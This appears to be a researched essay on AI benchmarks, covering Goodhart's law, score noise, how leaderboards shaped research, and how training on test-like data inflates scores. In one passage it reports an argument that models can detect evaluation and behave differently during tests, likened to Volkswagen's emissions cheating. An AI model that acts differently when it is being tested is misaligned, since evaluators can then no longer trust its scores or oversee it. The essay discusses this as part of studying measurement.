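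$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = 20] = \frac{100}{100 + 25} \times 20 = 0.8 \times 20 = 16.$$

On average, 4 of the 20 points are luck. If a large group of such models took a new test of the same kind, we should expect them to average 16 points above the mean, even if no developer had aimed at the original test. Luck alone would not explain a fall to 8.

Noise of this kind does little harm to the ranking. Every score shrinks by the same proportion, so the model with the highest score is still the best bet. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Part of what Goodhart noticed may have been regressional too, since the central banks chose the money measures with the steadiest records, and some of that steadiness was probably luck. But luck alone would make the chosen measures look ordinary later on, rather than make them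 the worst.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated the effect on real leaderboards. On SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of the software test SWE-bench, two of 173 models shared first place with 79.2%. The researchers drew 5,000 random samples of 268 tasks and ranked the models on each one. They measured how much higher each sample's winner scored on that sample than on all 500 tasks, then scaled the average difference down to match a 500-task test. They estimated that the top score was inflated by 0.9 percentage points, which gave the two leaders an adjusted score of 78.3%.

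To check the method, Xu and colleagues used half of each benchmark's tasks to pick a winner and the other half to rescore it. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. They estimated that first-place scores on 14 benchmarks were inflated by 0.09 to 3.86 points. Keeping test questions private would not reduce this inflation, because the luck comes from the limited number of questions, not from anyone having seen them.

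The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of these gains were smaller than 0.9 points. Gains this small do not show by themselves that the new leader was better. They may still be real, because the previous leaders' scores were presumably inflated as well, and all the models attempt the same tasks, so some of the luck cancels out in a comparison. Xu and colleagues put 13 models in the leading tier, meaning that the test could not reliably separate them.

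Rare but very large errors can do more damage. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also models a measure as the goal plus an error, and compares different distributions of error. With normally distributed errors, the law is very weak. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the most extreme scores come more from error than from merit, and among the top scorers a higher score goes with a worse result. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes this "strong" case from a "weak" one, in which selecting for still higher scores merely stops helping.

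A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, so the power-law result does not apply to it directly. Something similar could still happen if a fault in the marking program gave full marks to a few poor models, because anyone who chose by score alone would choose those models first.

### When developers divide their effort

Noise affects scores even if developers ignore the test. A target also changes what they do. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. A developer has 10 units of effort to divide between general work, $g$, and test practice, $h$, such as drilling a model on the types of question that a benchmark contains. Each unit of general work adds a point to both ability and score. Practice raises the score quickly at first and then more slowly:

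$$\text{score} = g + 4\sqrt{h}, \qquad g + h = 10.$$

A developer who does no practice scores 10. Moving a little effort from general work to practice subtracts one point per unit moved and adds $2/\sqrt{h}$ points, so it raises the score until $2/\sqrt{h} = 1$, at $h = 4$. The developer then puts 6 units into general work and scores $6 + 4 \times 2 = 14$.

The effect on ability depends on how far practice carries over to it. If practice does not carry over, ability is $g$, which falls from 10 to 6 while the score rises from 10 to 14. If ability is instead $g + 3\sqrt{h}$, it rises from 10 to 12, and the score overstates it by 2. More generally, if ability is $g + k\sqrt{h}$, it ends up at $6 + 2k$. The target therefore lowers ability if $k$ is below 2 and raises it if $k$ is above 2, although the score rises by 4 points in every case.

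When $k = 3$, a developer who cared only about ability would also do some practice, but less, stopping at 2.25 units with an ability of 12.25. The target therefore leads to slightly too much practice, but the model is still better than it would have been with none.

The effect on a ranking depends on who practises. If all developers make the same choice, every score is too high by the same amount and the order is still right. But if one developer practises, without carry-over, and a rival does not, the first scores 14 with an ability of 6 while the rival scores 10 with an ability of 10, and the leaderboard ranks them in the wrong order.

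Kirk explains in *Benchmarks Are Bad* that once a speed test for computer processors becomes important, chip companies tune their products and software to the programs it runs. Some of this work makes computers faster for their users, and some improves only the test result. Tuning for a test is ordinary engineering if the test resembles what people do with their computers.

Economists have studied divided effort since Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed workers who have several tasks and whose pay depends on imperfect measures of them. Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, adapt that analysis to benchmarks. An organiser decides how much weight each question gets in the total, and a developer responds by investing where the score will rise most for the money. For a single question, the best weight is

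$$v^* = \frac{x}{x + rs}\,w,$$

where $w$ is the value to society of better performance on it, $x$ is how readily effort improves that performance, $s$ is the noise in the result and $r$ is the developer's aversion to risk. With $x = 4$ and $rs = 1$, for example, the weight should be $0.8w$. Noise lowers the weight because a cautious developer takes a risk by investing in something that may not show up in the score. Practice that carries over to nothing useful has $w = 0$, so the question should get no weight at all.

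Most benchmarks weight all their questions equally. Haupt and colleagues examined what this would encourage, using a set of common language-model tests and a family of models with four billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning (further training on example questions with good answers) was the cheapest way to improve on about half the questions, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, was cheapest on about a third. More of the initial training on large amounts of text was cheapest on only 14%. Equal weighting would therefore encourage developers to focus on whatever fine-tuning can fix. The shares could be quite different for the leading models of 2026, which are far larger.

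### Whether AI adapts more completely than people

Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern were writing about people and institutions. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026) argue that AI models adapt to measurement more completely. A school that wants better exam results has to understand the exam, devise a way to prepare for it and persuade its teachers to go along, and people often ignore obvious ways of raising a score. Benchmarks in AI, according to Gasser and colleagues, feed directly into the reward that training maximises, so nobody has to work out how to beat the test. They add that models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. A model might then behave differently during the test, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars ran differently during emissions tests.

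The argument is most convincing when developers use reinforcement learning to train a model on tasks that closely resemble a benchmark, because training then reinforces any behavior that earns the reward. It is weaker for a held-out test, because people decide what to train on after seeing the scores, and they may hold back or be careless.

Adapting more fully to a measure also need not do more harm. In the effort model, a developer who optimises only partly might devote just one unit of effort to practice and score 13. If practice does not carry over, this developer's ability is 9, compared with 6 for one who optimises fully. But if ability is $g + 3\sqrt{h}$, both developers have an ability of 12. Gasser and colleagues treat the decay of measures under pressure as inevitable, but their argument supports this only where practice carries over poorly.

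### Telling the outcomes apart

Gasser and colleagues list signs that a benchmark is losing its value: sudden saturation, a narrowing spread among the best systems, contamination, and gains on the test that do not appear in real use. The first two would also appear if several developers had built excellent models. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) reports that the top of the field has become more crowded even though some developers' models have kept distinct strengths and weaknesses.

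Crowding can make a sound test appear to have deteriorated. In the noise example, suppose the variance of ability falls from 100 to 25 because weaker developers catch up, while the noise variance stays at 25. The share of a score difference that reflects ability drops from 0.8 to $25/(25+25) = 0.5$. Scores are now a less reliable guide to which model is better, although nobody has gamed the test. Comparisons of a test's quality over time should therefore use models with a similar range of ability, or correct for the difference.

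Divergence from other measures is more informative, and education researchers have long relied on it. If pupils have learned more, they should also do better on tests that carry no rewards or penalties. ASCD's *Better Tests Don't Guarantee Better Instruction* reports that gains on high-stakes school tests in the United States often did not carry over to such tests.

A model that has practised a type of question may do equally well on new questions of that type without being any better at the construct, the broader ability the benchmark is meant to measure, so the two need separate checks. Barnesian convergence, in which using a depiction brings the world closer to it, requires the fit between score and construct to improve. Higher ability doesn't guarantee this. If ability rises from 10 to 12 and the score from 10 to 14, the model has improved, but the score describes it less accurately than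 before. The fit would improve if a coding benchmark's scores had a correlation of 0.6 with success at real programming work before developers aimed at it and 0.8 afterwards, with a similar spread of ability among the models both times. Even then, someone would have to show that aiming at the benchmark caused the change, perhaps by comparing developers who pursued it with others who did not.

| Outcome | New questions of the same type | Other measures of the construct | Fit between score and construct |
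|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Top scorers fall back by about as much as chance predicts. | They show no general gain or loss. | It stays the same. |
| Degradation | Scores drop by more than chance predicts if developers fitted the old questions, but may hold up if they practised the type. | They stay flat or fall while benchmark scores rise. | It gets worse. |
| Real progress with an inflated score | Scores may drop, but newer models still beat older ones. | They rise by less than the benchmark scores would suggest. | Levels become less accurate, though the order of models may still be right. |
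| Barnesian convergence | Scores hold up, apart from chance. | They rise along with benchmark scores. | It improves: scores predict the other measures better than they did before developers aimed at the test. |

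## How the pursuit of top scores decides what gets researched

The pursuit of high scores affects which ideas researchers work on, as well as how reliable the scores are as a measure (Goodhart's law). First, researchers adopt a dataset as their common test. Reviewers, and later the press, then come to expect a top score on it. Methods that score well attract money, students and engineers, whose work raises the scores further. Other methods lose support, sometimes before anyone knows how good they could have become.

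### How a dataset becomes a standard

A dataset can become a benchmark almost by accident. In the late 1950s, several American laboratories had written programs to read handwritten characters, but each had tested only its own program. Two Bell Labs researchers, W. H. Highleyman and L. A. Kamentsky, asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the 1,800 characters on punched cards. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) recounts that they then used this data to test another method, which got 19.6% accuracy, compared with the 78.4% its inventors had reported.

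Highleyman offered to mail the cards to anyone who paid for copying and shipping. He warned that the collection was incomplete and that a proper standard would need more thought, but other laboratories used it because it was available and let them compare results. W. W. Bledsoe, one of the inventors of the method that had done badly, trained the method on data from 40 of the writers and tested it on data from the other ten. This is probably the first documented split between training and test data.

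Later benchmarks often caught on in much the same way. A team picks a dataset because it is convenient, its paper succeeds, and rival teams must then report results on the same data to claim an improvement. Newer datasets that fix the old one's faults tend to supplement rather than replace it.

By 2021 a great deal of machine-learning research relied on a few datasets. Bernard Koch and three colleagues counted how often researchers used datasets from some 400 institutions, and told AIhub that about 12 of those institutions had created the datasets that accounted for at least half of all use. Researchers also borrowed heavily from datasets made for other tasks. According to Orr and Kang, over 70% of the benchmark datasets in prominent computer-vision papers came from a different domain, so a method could succeed or fail on a test that wasn't designed for its purpose.

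A test can also outlast the problem it was designed for. In 2009, a team won Netflix's million-dollar prize by combining 104 algorithms to improve on the company's own predictions by 10%. Netflix never used the winning model. Its engineers thought the gain was too small to justify the work of running it. The company had also started streaming films, so it could observe what people watched instead of predicting how many stars they would give a DVD. Orr and Kang chose their cases because they were striking, so we can't infer from them how adoption usually goes.

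### Top scores as a condition of publication

*From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) gives the fullest account of how scores came to matter for careers. It draws on interviews with 45 people, including the government managers who introduced shared tests in the 1980s and researchers at Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Apple.

Koch and Peterson distinguish two ways of judging scientific work. In organic evaluation, other scientists use peer review and citation to decide, over months or years, whether a result is worth building on. They weigh accuracy against qualities such as simplicity, cost and explanatory power. In formal evaluation, researchers agree in advance on a test and a metric. Most sciences use both. Koch and Peterson argue that AI research came to rely so heavily on formal evaluation that a state-of-the-art score became necessary, though not sufficient,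 for acceptance at the major machine-learning conferences.

Papers also began to report results differently. Early papers often included a learning curve, which plots a method's accuracy against the number of training examples. Most later ones print only a table of final scores, with the best in bold. Suppose one method reaches 85% after a thousand examples and 90% after a million, while another reaches 60% and then 92%. Learning curves show that the first is much better when data are scarce, but the table shows only that the second has the higher final score. In *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, the computational linguists Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025) complain of their field's "growing obsession" with such tables.

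Campolo offers two hypotheses about why researchers went along with this. One is that benchmarks let people who disagree completely about what intelligence is put that argument aside, because they can still agree on which program made fewer errors. The other is that researchers enjoy the quick feedback. The linguist Mark Liberman compares repeated training and testing to gambling and calls it "addictive".

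Campolo's other hypothesis is that declaring a state of the art ties research to the present. With each paper, researchers try to beat the current best score by a little. When a test is saturated, somebody writes a harder one and the process repeats, so researchers expect a future much like the recent past. Campolo presents both ideas as starting points for research and has no new data to test them.

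*The Trust Paradox* (Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin, 2026) provides some evidence on how far this pressure extends. It reports interviews with eight computer scientists, five of them doctoral students. Three worked on natural language processing (NLP), two on human–computer interaction, two on systems and privacy, and one in another area. All three NLP researchers said reviewers expect a comparison with the best current models, and nobody else reported this pressure. The privacy researchers said their field judges work by formal proofs and guarantees. In human–computer interaction, reviewers accept that the models in a paper may no longer be the newest.

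If feeling this pressure were unrelated to a researcher's field, there would be a 1 in 56 chance that the three of the eight who felt it were exactly the three NLP researchers. This is weak evidence, because the eight were not a random sample and the pattern emerged only during the analysis. The pattern does fit what Koch and Peterson heard from a much larger group.

Leaderboards had much less influence on which models these researchers used in their own work. Seven of the eight relied mainly on colleagues' recommendations, and five had barely heard of leaderboards before the study. Sadeghi and colleagues describe a paradox in which all eight distrusted the rankings but used them as a rough guide. This claim is hard to reconcile with the five who barely knew the rankings existed, and the study's own tally includes only six sceptics.

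One participant said that reviewers in their field sometimes asked why they had not used larger models, which no university budget would have covered. An NLP researcher used leaderboards to find small areas where the leading models still did badly, and looked for new projects there.

### How deep learning took over

To see which methods gained from this, Koch and Peterson searched the titles, abstracts and topics of 90,000 papers, published between 1993 and 2018 in 14 leading AI venues, for keywords belonging to five approaches. They then used a statistical model to estimate when each approach's publication rate changed. Research on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, rose sharply in 2013, while research on the other approaches stayed roughly flat.

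An approach with a steady number of papers per year was shrinking as a share of the field, because the field was growing fast. For example, if an approach produces 500 papers a year while the field grows from 5,000 papers a year to 20,000, its share falls from 10% to 2.5%.

Benchmarks alone can't explain the change, since researchers had already been using them for about 25 years. In the 1990s and 2000s the field pursued decision trees, Bayesian networks, support vector machines and neural networks side by side. These methods scored about equally well, and reviewers and theorists still cared about qualities other than accuracy. Koch and Peterson describe a series of fashions in which each family of methods was popular for a time.

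This variety ended because one method's scores kept rising with spending. AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, was nearly identical in design to one that Yann LeCun had built in 1989. Its creators trained it on graphics cards made for video games, which let them make it far larger, with 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000. Its error rate was more than ten percentage points below any rival's. The other families of methods gained much less from such hardware or from bigger datasets.

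Adding data and computing power was now a fairly safe way to get a better score. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that it was the path of least resistance because, although the gains might shrink, "at least you are guaranteed" some, whereas nobody can schedule an intellectual breakthrough. Academics who needed publications had similar reasons to make small improvements to the current best model. Companies had the most money to spend on this. In 2022 the US government spent over 6 billion dollars on AI research, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least 20 billion.

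A later version of the study, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, calls the relationship between benchmarks and deep learning a symbiosis. Ranking by accuracy favoured large neural networks, and those networks were opaque, which made them harder to judge in any other way. A reviewer can examine how a small decision tree reaches its answers, but may have little besides the score for judging a network with millions of parameters.

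This account is plausible, but the publication counts do not test it. Cheap graphics cards, huge datasets and corporate money all arrived within a few years of each other, and deep learning might have taken over under any system of evaluation because it worked. Keyword counts also group together the quite different ideas that people have pursued under the label of deep learning. The interviews are better evidence of the mechanism because people explain why they made safe choices, though often with hindsight. Koch and Peterson attribute the result, which they call a "monoculture", to a combination of causes. They consider it unanswerable whether a monoculture is better or worse at producing knowledge than ordinary science.

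### What companies choose to highlight

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines which scores companies cite in their publicity. It covers the announcements of 139 models released in 2025 by 11 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The announcements mentioned 231 different benchmarks.

Most of these benchmarks were of little use for comparing models from different companies. Of the total, 146 (63.2%) were each mentioned by only one developer, and 89 appeared in the announcement of just one model. Only about 7% were highlighted by six or more of the 11 developers.

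To find the most popular benchmarks without giving too much weight to companies that release many models, Baack and colleagues ranked them by

$$\sqrt{N_{\text{developers}} \times N_{\text{releases}}}.$$

On this measure, a benchmark highlighted in 36 releases scores 18 if the releases come from nine developers and 6 if they all come from one. AIME 2025, a set of problems from an American mathematics competition for school pupils, came first, appearing in 46.8% of the announcements. If each announcement included it independently, two picked at random would both report it only about 22% of the time. For the tenth most frequent benchmark, which appeared in 24.5% of the announcements, the figure is 6%.

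Developers disagreed about what the shared tests measure. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a coding test, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes listed it under reasoning, and xAI at one point listed it under "Cost-efficient Intelligence".

Companies also create more of the benchmarks. Of the people who created the 231 benchmarks, 43.9% worked in industry and 39.0% in academia. For benchmarks published in 2025, the shares were 49.3% and 33.0%. Developers had helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results, and 19 of those were published in 2025.

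This looks like a reversal, because researchers in 2021 had relied on a small number of shared datasets. But Koch's team counted the use of datasets in research, while Baack and colleagues counted mentions in publicity, so comparing their counts can't establish a trend. Even so, the finding weakens the case that benchmarks dictate what gets built, because a company that can choose among hundreds of tests, or write its own, has less need to change its model to win any particular one. The pressure to score well is presumably strongest on the few tests that nearly everyone reports, and on the indices of independent firms such as Artificial Analysis, which run the same tests on every model.

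Attention can shift quickly, as it did toward agents in 2025. All 12 strategic planning benchmarks in the collection came out that year, as did 7 of the roughly 13 that test the use of several tools together. Announcements mentioned mathematics and coding less often as the year went on. We can't tell from this whether the new tests led companies to build agents or whether companies already building them looked for tests to advertise them with. The second explanation seems at least as likely.

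Baack and colleagues also argue that criticism of a benchmark hardly affects its popularity. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions it had checked in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, had official answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the announcements that cited the exam came after this report. This supports their argument less than it seems to, because the exam was new in 2025 and nearly half of the year remained, and citations might have grown faster without the criticism.

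The study covers one year and excludes the longer technical documents that accompany many models. It describes the tests companies advertise, which may differ a good deal from those their engineers use to make decisions.

### Ideas that score badly at first

The last of the four steps, in which promising methods lose support, is the most serious charge against benchmarks. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, base it on the biological concept of exaptation, in which a trait that evolved for one function becomes important for another. For example, bones from the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became part of the middle ear. Ideas can also find second uses. Engineers designed graphics cards for video games, and machine-learning researchers later found them ideal for training neural networks. But an idea can only find its second use if somebody keeps supporting it until then.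 Lotfi and colleagues argue that this is less likely in a field that judges work mainly by benchmark scores, and they call the resulting loss an "exaptation tax".

A hypothetical example shows how requiring high scores could hold back a new method. Suppose an established method scores 80 on the main benchmark and gains a point a year. A new method scores 60 and also gains a point a year because few people work on it, but it would gain four with many people. With that support, it would catch up in under seven years. If reviewers and funders are only interested in methods that score within ten points of the best, the support never comes and the gap stays at 20. If cheaper hardware then adds 12 points to the new method alone, the gap falls to 8, more people work on it, and it overtakes the old method within three years.

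The threshold also saves money, because most methods that score 60 would never have improved much. It does harm only where early scores predict later ones poorly.

Lotfi and colleagues offer several cases of delay:

- Researchers published neural approaches to machine translation by 1997, but statistical systems dominated until about 2014.
- The LSTM, a type of neural network for processing sequences, also dates from 1997. It attracted few citations for about a decade and later powered voice assistants.
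- Around 2000, support vector machines scored better than neural networks on the benchmarks of the time, and most of the field followed them.

In each case the method lacked the computing power and data that eventually made it work. Neural translation in 1997 would have produced poor translations whatever test its critics used, so it is hard to say how much of the delay came from benchmarks rather than slow computers. Lotfi and colleagues partly concede this. They describe the move to support vector machines as locally rational and say that benchmarks did not prevent neural translation. But they also argue, probably correctly, that a newcomer had to beat rivals who had spent years tuning their systems to the test.

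Another of their examples almost counts against their argument, because reviewers evidently recognised a promising idea without a record score. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to spot the fakes, did not claim better results than existing methods. One reviewer thought it might not be strong enough for the conference, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

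Lotfi and colleagues think that the tax is highest in research on safety and alignment. People disagree about what it would mean for a system to be interpretable or aligned with human values, whereas they can usually agree on whether a photograph contains a bird. If researchers settle early on a convenient measure, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests, they may get very good at improving it and stop looking for a better definition. Judging by their announcements, companies do not yet compete much on such measures. According to Baack and colleagues, none of the 231 benchmarks that developers highlighted dealt with bias, potential harms or security against manipulated prompts.

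As a remedy, Lotfi and colleagues suggest that conferences rank submissions in several ways, such as by novelty and by benchmark results, and accept the best from each ranking. Work protected from benchmark competition would have a limited time to show its value. They also cite mathematical models of scientific communities in which closely connected groups agree faster, but loosely connected groups more often reach the right answer.

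### Settling disputes and letting outsiders win

Benchmarks have also rescued ideas that experts had dismissed. One was the statistical approach that won DARPA's 1987 speech test. John Makhoul, who helped build the winning model at the company BBN, told Koch and Peterson that linguists had derided such models as "dumb engineering". BBN only narrowly beat Carnegie Mellon University's system of hand-written rules that year, but the statistical model won easily the next year, when five more teams took part. The contest settled a years-long argument over the two approaches, although it used a crude measure that counted correctly transcribed words and ignored grammar and meaning.

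ImageNet did the same for neural networks. They were unfashionable before 2012, partly because they were difficult to train and lacked the guarantees of finding a good solution that many theorists valued. When Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht accepted an award at the NeurIPS conference in 2017, they recalled the "rigor police" who had once kept authors honest there, and compared deep learning to alchemy. LeCun replied that keeping to methods because they have a theory is like looking for lost car keys under a street light. If researchers had required proofs in 2012, they might well have rejected neural networks again, but a clear win on a public test was much harder to ignore.

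Hardt accepts nearly all criticisms of benchmarks, including that they narrow research and favour large companies, but insists that they worked. ImageNet supported steady improvement for almost a decade despite intense competition. CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, was good enough for researchers to test designs with little compute before scaling them up, and more than 15,000 papers report results on it. The statistician David Donoho, whom Campolo quotes, goes further, saying that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that applied the common task framework systematically.

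Donoho's pattern has more than one possible explanation. Shared tests may cause progress, or some problems may be both easy to score and easy to make progress on. Recht has described machine learning as a huge parallel search in which people concentrate on goals where they can improve step by step and ignore the rest. If he is right, success and benchmarks would appear together even if benchmarks contributed little.

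The two sides disagree less about the history of neural networks than it first seems. Lotfi and colleagues point out that a small group of researchers had to keep the idea going through decades in which it scored poorly, and that later progress on benchmarks built on their work. Hardt's argument is about that later progress. Shared tests seem to be useful for identifying a method once it is ready, but not for sustaining research on it until then.

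### Research without benchmarks

Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe what AI research would have become without benchmarks. This is a serious objection for them because every neglected idea they can name eventually succeeded, while the ideas that disappeared for good left no evidence of what they might have done. Lotfi and colleagues answer by comparing research to conservation, where we cannot know which extinct species would have mattered but still have reason to protect variety. They also cite an analysis of 110,000 AI papers by Klinger and colleagues, which found that the range of topics had stopped widening and that companies' research was less varied than universities'. Lotfi and colleagues do not claim that benchmarks were the only cause.

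The nearest comparison to benchmark-driven research is the field before 1987, when DARPA funded "people, not projects". In practice, this meant a few famous researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon and their students. Programme managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. According to a history that Koch and Peterson quote, they picked up clues from speakers' body language and nervousness. Neural networks fared badly under this system too. Interest in them collapsed for more than a decade after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book in 1969 that attacked the simple networks of the day. No benchmark was involved in that collapse, so prestige and argument can narrow a field as well as scores can. The comparison is loose, though, because early AI also had far slower computers.

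A better test would compare similar pieces of research that differ only in how the field treated them. Lotfi and colleagues suggest that conferences choose partly at random among papers of nearly equal quality, so that reviewers' shared habits don't decide every case. If a conference did this and kept records, researchers could follow the papers that won the draw and those that lost it to find out how much early acceptance affects whether other people take up an idea. They could then check whether early acceptance matters more for papers without a top score.

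## Training on data that resembles the test

Benchmarks also affect what data developers use to train models. A developer who wants a better score on school mathematics can train a model on thousands of similar problems without copying any from the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) calls this "training on the test task", which means training a model using knowledge of the kind of task in a benchmark. It differs from contamination, in which the test items themselves get into the training data.

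### How knowledge of a test gets into training

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection, mostly from the web. This stage, called pretraining, produces a base model. Later stages, called post-training, teach it to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

From late 2023, developers' technical reports mentioned practices that make pretraining more like the tests. The developers of Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo added instruction data, or requests paired with good responses, to the pretraining data. Stability AI rewrote some of StableLM 2's pretraining data to look more like question answering.

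Benchmarks can also guide which ordinary text developers train on. A developer might train several small models on different mixtures of web pages, code and books, score each one on standard benchmarks, and use the best-scoring mixture for the full-sized model. Google and Meta used extensive experiments of this kind to choose the data for Gemma and Llama 3. This works without anyone writing practice questions, and the developers may not think of it as preparing for a test.

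### Choosing text by its resemblance to a benchmark

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a paper from Apple, studies the effect of making this selection explicit. Its method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), starts with a sample of ten million web documents and over 14,000 example questions from the training sets of ten benchmarks, including MMLU. A program turns each document and question into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The researchers then rank the documents by their similarity to each question and score every document by its best rank. A page about photosynthesis can therefore score highly by closely matching one biology question, even if it is unrelated to the others. The researchers then train a simple classifier to predict these scores and use it to select the highest-scoring tenth of the whole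 collection.

The researchers trained more than 500 models to compare selection methods. Models trained on BETR's choices reached the same average score on ten benchmarks as models trained on the best existing selections, using only 35–55% as much computing power. Leaked answers do not explain the gain. Average accuracy was 62.3% when the researchers matched documents to the benchmarks' training questions and 62.4% when they matched them to the test questions, and removing documents that overlapped with the test made almost no difference.

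They could also steer a model towards one ability at the expense of others. When they selected text to match WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, the model scored 72.2% on WinoGrande but only 27.7% on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25%. Selecting text to match MMLU raised that score to 53.0%.

Targeting all ten benchmarks together avoided such extremes but still lowered scores on other benchmarks. In a larger experiment with seven-billion-parameter models (parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network), the model trained on targeted data averaged 66.5% on the ten benchmarks, compared with 64.8% for a model trained on a standard data selection called DCLM-Baseline. On 39 other benchmarks, the targeted model averaged 44.2%, compared with 46.3% for the DCLM-Baseline model. The paper presents this as an example of Goodhart's law.

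This comparison is probably a little unfair to the targeted model. DCLM-Baseline was developed by trying out candidate data selections on benchmarks, and the 39 tests come from the same project's evaluation suite. Its selection method may therefore have been indirectly tuned to those tests to some extent. In that case, the experiment compares open targeting with hidden targeting, and the targeted model's lower score shows less about how much targeting lowers performance in general.

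Targeting a wide range of tests worked better. When the researchers selected text to match only the 39 other benchmarks, the model averaged 65.0% on the original ten, about the same as DCLM-Baseline. Accuracy on the original ten barely changed as the number of target benchmarks increased from one to five, then rose steadily as the researchers added more.

These experiments are unusually good evidence of cause because the researchers changed which benchmarks they aimed at, kept the model and the amount of training the same, and got models with different abilities. But a controlled experiment can't show how much developers' actual practices have contributed to rising scores.

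### Newer and older models at equal compute

To estimate that contribution, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. They tested all of them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The comparison has to allow for compute, the amount of calculation used in training, because models trained with more of it usually score higher. The researchers estimated compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). By this formula, Llama 2 70B took about $8.4 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations and Llama 3 8B about $7.2 \times 10^{23}$. The totals are close even though Llama 2 70B is almost nine times larger, because Meta trained it on only 2 trillion tokens and Llama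 3 8B on 15 trillion.

They then fitted this equation to the scores:

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r.$$

$A$ is a model's accuracy, $C$ is its pretraining compute, and $r$ is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU and practically zero on GSM8K. Extra compute makes no difference up to a threshold $c_e$. Beyond it, accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, at a rate of $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the average lead of a newer model over an older one with the same compute.

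Suppose the threshold is $10^{22}$ operations and each tenfold increase beyond it adds 0.2 to the score (both values are invented). An older model with $10^{24}$ operations is two tenfold increases past the threshold, so it should score $0.25 + 0.2 \times 2 = 0.65$ on MMLU. If $\theta$ is 0.073, a newer model with the same compute should score 0.723.

The researchers found that value of $\theta$ for MMLU, a lead of 7.3 percentage points. On GSM8K, the lead was 19.1 points. At face value, developers had learned to get much better performance from the same compute.

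Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each benchmark and tested it again. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems from two public collections. The models made three passes through each set, which is very little extra training. For Llama 2, the multiple-choice training amounted to less than 0.005% of the tokens it had seen in pretraining.

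After this training, the gap between newer and older models on each benchmark was about half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. On MMLU, the older models were ahead. Newer models gained relatively little, while some older ones that had scored no better than guessing gained more than ten points. We would expect this if the newer models had already had a lot of similar training.

Training settings don't seem to explain the result. When the researchers picked the most favourable learning rate for each newer model and left the older models' rates unchanged, the newer models again led by only half a point on MMLU. The researchers also repeated the comparison with 36 post-trained models. The newer ones led by 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K before the extra practice, and by 0.1 and 2.7 afterwards.

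Fine-tuning removed the newer models' advantage, but it did not make all models alike. Models trained with more compute still scored higher afterwards, and on MMLU the equation fitted the scores better than before, explaining about 99% of the variation instead of 94%.

### Two ways of recreating the gap

If newer models outperform older ones mostly because they have had more practice on test-like data, giving older models that practice should reproduce the gap. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of older models once on the same practice data and compared them with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than real newer models did. When the researchers then fine-tuned both the originals and the copies, the gaps fell to 0.6 points.

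They also trained a classifier to distinguish older models from newer ones using only their compute and score. On GSM8K, it was correct 74% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 52.5%, close to chance, when the older models had been fine-tuned.

Another check changed the test instead of the models. ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, both have four possible answers per question, but evaluators usually don't show these to the model. They calculate the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question and count the most probable one as its choice, a method called cloze evaluation. MMLU instead lists the options A to D in the prompt, and the model has to pick one.

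Newer models had no significant lead on ARC or HellaSwag with cloze evaluation. When the researchers rewrote the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Fine-tuning all models on the multiple-choice practice set reduced these gaps to about a point, although the set was designed for MMLU. Giving MMLU as a cloze test also cut the newer models' lead, from 6.8 points to 0.8.

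This check is the most informative part of the study because it changed only the format of the questions, not the knowledge needed to answer them. If newer models had memorised ARC's answers, or had learned more science from the same amount of compute, they should have done better in both formats. They did better only when choosing from a lettered list, which suggests that they had become better at multiple-choice tests.

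Results on five other benchmarks were more mixed. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, had chosen these benchmarks for a new version of its leaderboard, partly because it suspected that models had been trained on the old ones or on very similar data.

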